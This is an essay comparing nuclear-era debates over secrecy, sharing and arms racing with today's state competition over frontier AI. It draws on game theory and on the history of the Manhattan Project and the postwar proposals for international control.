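# Withholding or Racing: Nuclear-Era Arguments and the Competition Between States over AI

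## The choices a state faces over a powerful new technology

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Scientists and officials then argued over whether to build it, whether to publish what they knew, and whether to tell their allies or their enemies. These arguments continued after the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945 and after the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Researchers, company heads and politicians now make many of the same arguments about AI, especially about the competition between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to make arguments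 about AI.

The central question in both the nuclear and AI debates is when holding back makes a state and the world safer, and when it only gives a rival the lead. The answer depends on what the state holds back, how easily others can make or copy it, and what the rival wants.

### Four decisions

People use the word "withholding" for four different choices. A state can decline to build a weapon, build it but keep the science unpublished, refuse to share what it has with an ally, a rival or an international body, or try to deny others the materials they would need. It can combine these choices in almost any way. During the Second World War the United States built atomic bombs as fast as it could while it censored publication, worked with Britain, told the Soviet Union almost nothing and bought up uranium ore abroad. It was withholding and racing at once, if racing means speeding up development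 to have a technology before a rival does.

The four choices have different drawbacks. A government can later reverse a decision not to build, but not a decision to publish. Keeping a scientific result secret delays a rival only until the rival's own scientists find it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of the early nuclear years Hatz summarises, argue that secrecy can also badly damage an organisation's deliberation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

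The Franck Report (1945), written by a group of scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, considered secrecy and cornering the supply of raw materials separately, and rejected both as ways to avoid an arms race. Canada, Belgium and British India controlled the largest known uranium deposits. But the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was already mining radium, and the scientists thought the chance that it would find no large reserves was too small for a country to rely on for its security.

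The state that is ahead gives up the most by sharing. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), advisers to the US State Department proposed international control, which means putting the dangerous parts of a technology under an international body instead of national governments. They accepted that the United States would eventually have to transfer its practical skill and some of its plants to that body, and that it would lose nearly all of its advantage once the plan was in full operation.

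### Why a bomb is hard to make

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate, but in a bomb it multiplies until the material blows itself apart, about a millionth of a second later.

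A small lump of uranium-235 does not explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. Above a certain amount, the critical mass, enough of them hit other nuclei for the reaction to grow. A bomb therefore has to keep the material below that point until it is used, then bring it together very fast. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium at another down a gun barrel. This design was so simple that its makers used it without a full test. The bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze 6.2 kilograms of plutonium and had a yield of about 21,000 tons.

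Physicists in any advanced country could work out the principle of an atomic bomb from published science, but they could not easily get fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the bomb's chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and weighs about one per cent more per atom. An enrichment plant has to use that small difference in weight over and over again to separate the two. Plutonium is practically absent from nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and workers must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Both methods require industrial plants, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went into them.

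Governments had something to control because nobody could produce atomic energy without uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observed that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if clay or iron could also yield it. Controlling fissile material is still central to efforts against proliferation, the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to more states or groups. This is difficult because the same materials and processes also produce electricity and medical isotopes, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains in its primer on the subject, so inspectors who find an enrichment plant still have to establish what its owner wants it for.

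A hydrogen bomb adds a second stage to a fission bomb. The fission bomb goes off first, and its X-rays compress and heat a separate package of fuel, where light hydrogen nuclei fuse into heavier ones and release more energy. The power of a pure fission bomb is limited in practice, because a designer can pack only so much fissile material together before it becomes critical by itself. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so the designer can keep adding it. The first full American test, in 1952, released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. But a state still needs fissile material, because it needs a working fission bomb to set off the fusion stage.

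### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one requires data, algorithms and compute, which means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers or more, called model weights, which start out random. During training, the algorithm compares each prediction with the word that followed, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, or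 many more, running for weeks or months.

All of that expense goes into producing the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others guard their weights because a rival state could steal them and close much of a gap at very little cost, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out. A thief who takes six kilograms of plutonium has enough for one bomb and leaves the owner with six kilograms less, whereas copying a file gives the whole model to the thief and anyone he shares it with.

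Chips are the closer counterpart to fissile material, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Hatz finds that several proposals apply the logic of nuclear non-proliferation to AI by focusing on the supply chain for advanced chips. She also records the standard objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single class of weapon, private companies do much of the work, and outsiders have trouble detecting digital activity. Even so, the four decisions have recognisable counterparts in AI. A state can limit the training of more powerful models, restrict the publication of methods or weights, choose with whom to share access and safety techniques, and block exports of chips.

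### Three games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide at the same time whether to show restraint or race. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's rank and the second is B's. The rankings follow *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985).

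The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects whom the police question separately and who each gain by informing on the other. A state in this position would most like to race while its rival holds back, and most fears the reverse.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by restraining. Promises do not help, since each side would gain by breaking its own. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that racing is no longer the only rational choice if the two sides play the game repeatedly without a fixed end. But this requires the loser of one round to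 be able to play the next, and people who expect AI to give the winner a decisive military advantage doubt that it could.

In the assurance game, often called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. A state in this game prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including a lead over its rivals.

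| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best to restrain if B restrains, and to race if B races. Either outcome is stable once both sides expect it. How sure A has to be of B depends on how bad it would be to guess wrong. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for each state if both restrain, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that restrains alone. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If falling behind would be a disaster, so that the 0 becomes −100, each state still ranks the outcomes in the same order and the game is still an assurance game, but A now has to be about 93 per cent sure of B before restraint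 is the better choice. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind such spirals of insecurity, and the example shows why that fear can prevent cooperation even between states that both want it.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
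|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

State A should race if it expects state B to give way, and give way if it expects B to race. Each state therefore has a reason to look reckless, and both may go too far in doing so.

A policy that works in one of these games can fail in another. In an assurance game, verification (checking that the other party keeps an agreement) may be enough, because each state only needs to know that the other is holding back. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is holding back can win by racing, so an agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. In chicken, a state that proves it will hold back whatever its rival does gives that rival a reason to race.

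Another possibility is what Oye calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. He advises suspecting Deadlock first whenever two states are in conflict, before asking why they missed a common interest.

### Disagreement over which game it is

Governments seldom write their preferences down, and when they do they may leave out a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It concluded that building was the better choice, but did not mention the case in which neither country built, which might have suited both.

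More often, the two camps in a debate expect the same result from every combination of the two states' choices except one. In Jervis's account, opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how much danger the United States would face if it alone held back. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

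A state's beliefs about its rival can matter as much as the payoffs. The psychologist Scott Plous proposed that the superpowers faced a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual reductions to any other outcome and dreaded disarming alone, but believed that the other side most wanted to arm while it disarmed. If state A has the preferences of the assurance game but thinks state B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, A expects B to race and so races too. B does the same, and each sees the other's weapons as proof that it was right. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, drew on a survey of the US Senate, on stand-ins for the Soviet elite and on public declarations. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, added Australian and Israeli legislators, whom he asked to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. He acknowledged that real preferences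 had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. The evidence is also weak, since politicians have good reason to tell a survey that they favour mutual disarmament, and legislators in third countries can only guess at what the superpowers' leaders want.

Archival records sometimes differ from public declarations. In May 1955 the Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks then failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that Washington had not wanted an agreement at the time. The episode was therefore a case of Deadlock, although theorists had treated it as a prisoner's dilemma.

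Writers on AI do not agree on which game applies either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The columnist Andreas Kluth tries all three games on the AI race in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. The article also quotes President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI wins", which amounts to a claim that racing alone is the best outcome (4) and restraining alone the worst (1).

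Katzke and Futerman argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint even to a lead of their own, because a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could bring on a war or produce a system that nobody controls. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the competition as a game that changes with the perceived cost of losing control, the gap between the two states and the size of the winner's advantage. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, a race is the only stable outcome in their model when the perceived cost of losing control is low and the two states are nearly level.

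## Physicists' secrecy and the race against a German bomb, 1933–1945

### A secret patent and a failed pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, began to worry about atomic bombs in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element might do this, and the mechanisms he first considered would not have worked. But he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes a war fought with atomic weapons, and he did not want the idea of a chain reaction to become public.

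At the time, a patent was the only legal way for a scientist to control how his work was used. Szilard applied for one on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The patent had little effect. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the chain reaction independently in 1934, and the patent played no part when British officials took up the subject in 1939. Katja Grace later studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them. According to this summary, it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither.

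Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, and thought a cautious scientist should play down the possibility. Szilard thought caution meant assuming that it would happen. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

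The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. At the end of March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr thought the attempt would probably fail but went along with it.

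The French refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and as far as his group knew, the plan came from two refugees of little standing. The group wanted money to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb, and feared that whoever published first would get it. It expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. It also believed the Americans had already published, because a news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery in February. On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April.

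Most of the laboratories would keep quiet if the others did, as in an assurance game. The French thought that someone had already broken the silence. A single publication ends such a pact, so the decision falls to whichever party worries least about the consequences. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) links the episode to what Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. He notes that Fermi's willingness to be outvoted is the kind of remedy they recommend.

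After the second French paper, George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their authorities. On 29 April officials in Berlin held a secret meeting on fission, and a war office project followed at once. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. This may overstate its influence, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission. But only the groups in Paris and New York were then attempting the difficult neutron measurement, so a pact might have gained some months.

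### American censorship in 1940

Physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists did not. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design, persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis, and suggested paying young physicists extra for the publications they gave up. The US government's uranium committee left censorship to the scientists.

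In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publishing it. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists reporting the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The two had not noticed what their discovery meant for fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him fission papers before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government involvement and well over a year before the United States entered the war.

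Weart thinks Turner's withheld paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. But as Ord points out, German physicists worked out the use of plutonium themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. The Soviet programme missed the published neptunium paper for three years, until its spies reported that plutonium mattered. In this case, the choice to withhold or publish made little difference, because the Germans were already thinking along the same lines and the Soviets were not.

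### The dispute over graphite

Fermi's measurement of graphite is the secret most likely to have changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that absorbs very few neutrons but slows them so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and came mostly from one plant in Norway. A working reactor would give a country plutonium without the cost of enriching uranium.

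In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon captures neutrons. Their result was 3.0 millibarns, a measure of the chance of capture expressed as a target area. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from the Siemens company and measured 7.5 millibarns for carbon, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that no reactor could work if the figure was above 7.8. Bothe judged graphite unsuitable, and the German programme came to depend on heavy water from the Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

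Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have altered the course of the war. Ord thinks withholding it probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, but he also reports, as evidence against this, that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

Both accounts assume that Bothe's error misled the German programme. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that it did not. Bothe let neutrons spread through a ball of graphite and measured how far they typically got before capture, the diffusion length L, which was about 36 centimetres. He then used the formula

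capture = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and S measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons without absorbing them. His value for S was too low, at 4 barns instead of about 4.9, so his result for capture came out too high, at 9.2 millibarns. Fermi's team used nearly the same wrong value.

Bothe next had to separate the carbon's neutron absorption from that of its impurities. He burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon. But a boron atom captures neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, and some of the boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, which nobody fully understood at the time. Fermi burned his own sample within two weeks of Bothe, and he too found less than half of the boron he expected.

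In April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected a boron impurity of about seven atoms per million in the Siemens graphite, which contradicts Ord's statement that the Germans never discovered their mistake. Army reviewers acknowledged the boron in February 1942 but still rejected graphite, because they thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put neutron capture at 7.7 millibarns in the Siemens graphite and between 4.1 and 5.5 in four American graphites. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a manufacturer to turn it into graphite. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

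A former Siemens manager, however, wrote to Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, in 1947 that the company could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time. Park and colleagues suspect he meant heating the graphite to about 3,000°C, which removes many impurities but not boron. This is a guess, since few of the company's records on its raw materials are available. Still, their argument makes Fermi's secret look less valuable. His figure would have confirmed Heisenberg's 1939 prediction that pure carbon was a good moderator, and might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking for a cleaner source, but it would not have given them one. The British, who did not have the figure either, also thought carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans corrected them.

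### What the silence gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Ord, who dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and does not mention Flerov, doubts that the United States could realistically have prevented it. How much the letter mattered is unclear, since Soviet spies had already obtained a summary of British bomb research in 1941.

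Keeping the bomb effort itself secret may have mattered more than keeping the physics secret. Ord compares a government's position in those years to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner receives anything. Officials did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, so they hesitated to commit large sums, and proof that a rival had done so would have removed much of their doubt. He thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known how far the Americans had got. It is unclear whether Germany did know. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), published on Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein found hardly anything written on the subject and warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it was unaware of the American project.

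Grace concludes that, judging by the odds beforehand, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz adds from the full study that Szilard's campaign probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead.

### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

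Szilard wanted the United States to keep its nuclear research secret and to speed it up. In the summer of 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which warned that Germany might be working on a bomb. Popular accounts such as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* trace the Manhattan Project to this letter. Grace finds a weaker connection, because the uranium committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years of government support, out of a total of $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945.

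The stronger push came from Britain. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only a pound or two of it, compared with an earlier French estimate of 44 tons. Their figure was much too low, but it made the bomb look feasible. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat to use one in return. They therefore urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to attack first. Their argument relied on deterrence, preventing an act by threatening harm greater than its gain.

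Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The Americans eventually spent more than 40 times that on their uranium plants. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied, learned this, and told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who pressed the case in Washington. Ord considers it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

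### Germany drops out

Germany had a government uranium programme before Britain or the United States. Hitler's plans for a quick victory collapsed in December 1941, when the Red Army drove the Germans back outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. The German army's ordnance office announced that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. In its review of 28 February 1942, the office concluded that the work would not decide the war, and it handed the programme to the civilian education ministry.

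In April 1942 German physicists produced more neutrons in a test reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans did. They did not use this success to ask for a much larger programme. In June they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Hitler saw little value in the subject, and Germany had no labour or raw materials to spare. The physicists carried on with small heavy-water experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

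General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and the project received high priority for supplies that month. More than 99 per cent of American spending on the bomb therefore came after the German army had given up on building one.

The Allies did not know this, and Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German programme when they tried so hard to destroy its heavy water. Their ignorance made them more afraid. After the first American reactor started up in December 1942, physicists reasoned that Germany might have had one for years and might use its radioactive products to poison food. By mid-1943 some of them were studying such a weapon themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

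Better information came with the invasion of Europe. The Alsos mission, a group of American soldiers and scientists, followed the front to seize documents and question physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, credits the wartime effort with assessing the German programme correctly.

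Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, heard late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He resigned and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. In 1985 he recalled that those who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

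The project also had great momentum. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about half of its total spending occurred that year. In 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

### Was it worth racing?

Critics of the project argue that the scientists raced to beat Germany to the bomb when Germany was not racing. They say the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since the United States was unlikely to have spent 0.4 per cent of its national income on them in peacetime. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the world might have been readier to control it. The critics see the same mistake in the American missile programme of the late 1950s. They conclude that scientists should make sure a rival is racing before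 they join in, and should be wary of secrecy that stops them from finding out. Einstein came to share the regret, and said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing."

The figure of a decade is a guess. Britain and the Soviet Union also had programmes, and either might have gone ahead without the Americans, though more slowly. Checking for a rival would not have stopped the scientists at the outset either, because between 1939 and 1941 they would have found one.

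Ord defends the decision to race based on what the people who made it could have known. German chemists had discovered fission, the German government had committed itself early, and the country had the industry to build a bomb. By his account, Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it lacked scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out. If only the Allies built a bomb, they would have wasted a great deal of money and brought a terrible weapon into the world sooner, but if only Germany built one, Hitler would have had a monopoly. Ord admits that signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly, so racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely. But it protected against a German monopoly, which the scientists feared most.

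The case for building a bomb as insurance against a German one was strong in 1940 and still reasonable in 1942. It weakened as Germany lost the war, and by December 1944 it was very weak. The Allies should also have tried to find out sooner what Germany was doing, since even a large intelligence effort would have cost very little compared with a project of nearly two billion dollars.

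## Whether to share atomic knowledge: the American debate of 1944–1946

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1944 the United States and Britain were building the bomb together and hiding it from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to share information fully and to tell no other country unless both consented. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace.

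Niels Bohr, who had gone along with the physicists' publication pact of 1939, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the atomic bomb project when he reached England. He concluded that the American and British governments should speak to the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr 1950), he printed much of his memorandum to Roosevelt and explained that he hoped to revive the discussion.

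Bohr argued that any lead would be temporary. The project, though immense, had proved smaller than physicists had expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the fissile material. Without an agreement on control, the advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret race, he argued, states would have to open their industries and even their military preparations to one another. No government would accept this unless it gained security in return, and none could know whether the others would accept it until somebody raised the subject.

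He wanted the Americans to raise it early. In a second memorandum in March 1945, he warned that if they waited until their preparations were far advanced, the offer would look like an attempt at coercion, to which no great nation would submit. They could begin without revealing much, by asking each government what it would do if atomic energy, which physicists everywhere already understood in outline, became practical.

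Hatz groups Bohr's appeals with the later plans to hand the technology to an international body, but in 1944 Bohr was asking for something smaller. He wanted talks to find out whether the Soviet Union preferred mutual restraint to a race, as players do in an assurance game. Stalin could have given a friendly answer and kept building a bomb, but Bohr expected the concessions each state offered to show whether it was sincere.

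Churchill distrusted Bohr. He and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park in September 1944 and rejected the idea of informing the world about the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) shows that they also agreed to continue their own military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat. They ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies had already reported the project to Moscow, so the secrecy protected less than either leader knew.

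### How long would the monopoly last?

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to any of his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, guessed its general content from a talk at the White House and complained that the President had thought the matter "only part way through" (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). Bush feared that a closely held monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts and eventually lead to a catastrophic war.

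At the end of September Bush and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, gave Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, a plan of their own. They thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose staff could enter every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the plan on to Roosevelt.

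General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) argued that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and peace more likely. He thought poorly of Soviet industry and hoped to control the world's uranium supply. In June 1944 the United States and Britain had set up a joint trust to buy ore, especially from an exceptionally rich mine in the Belgian Congo. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little usable ore of its own. Szilard recalled that in May 1945 Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, told him Groves had said Russia had no uranium.

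The Franck Report, written by Chicago scientists in June 1945, disagreed about the ore, as the first section explained. It also pointed out that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940. It estimated that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, but would need eight or ten to catch up if the Americans kept working hard.

Industrialists based their own estimates on what their companies had built. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant, thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build one like it, even with the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet factories could achieve the necessary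 precision. After the meeting, the committee expected the American lead to last three to ten years.

| Forecast | Years to a Soviet bomb | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3–4 | A country with good scientists and industry can repeat the work |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | 3–4 to overcome the head start, 8–10 to draw level | Soviet physicists know the principles and will find ore |
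| Interim Committee, June 1945 | 3–10 | Skilled workers and precise manufacturing are the main obstacle |
| Stimson's advisers, September 1945 | 4–20 | The United States gives no help |
| Groves, 1945 | 20 | Ore is scarce and Soviet industry is weak |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves was right that rich ore was scarce, but a government willing to pay could mine poor ore instead. The shorter forecasts were much closer, though partly by luck, since they did not account for the designs Soviet spies stole.

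Expecting the atomic monopoly to be short did not by itself make anyone favour sharing, since a short lead was also a reason to hurry. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, most of those at the Interim Committee's 31 May meeting wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being, even though they accepted that the secrets would not keep for long. Byrnes wanted to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable.

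Some scientists therefore questioned what a lead was worth. In August 1945, Robert Oppenheimer and the committee's other scientific advisers wrote to Stimson that they could not outline a programme that would keep the United States ahead for decades. They also could not promise that a lead would protect the country from terrible destruction, because they expected no defence that could reliably stop atomic weapons (*Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson*, published by Teaching American History). The Franck group had similarly argued that America's people and factories were so concentrated in cities that a larger stock of bombs would not save the country from a surprise attack.

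### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson moved between the two camps. In April 1945, he told the new president that whether to share the weapon was "a primary question of our foreign relations" and that control would require inspection rights that nobody had ever contemplated (Stimson, 1945, *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*). In July, after dealing with Soviet officials at the Potsdam conference, he doubted that any system of control could work with a police state. He suggested that the United States use its monopoly to change the Soviet system first.

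By September Stimson had given up on demanding internal reform from the Soviet Union, because he thought the demand would cause so much resentment that it would make reform less likely. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dated 11 September, proposed a direct offer to Moscow after consultation with Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent, and the three could share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson insisted that the offer come from Washington because he believed Soviet leaders would not take seriously a scheme that many small nations had debated.

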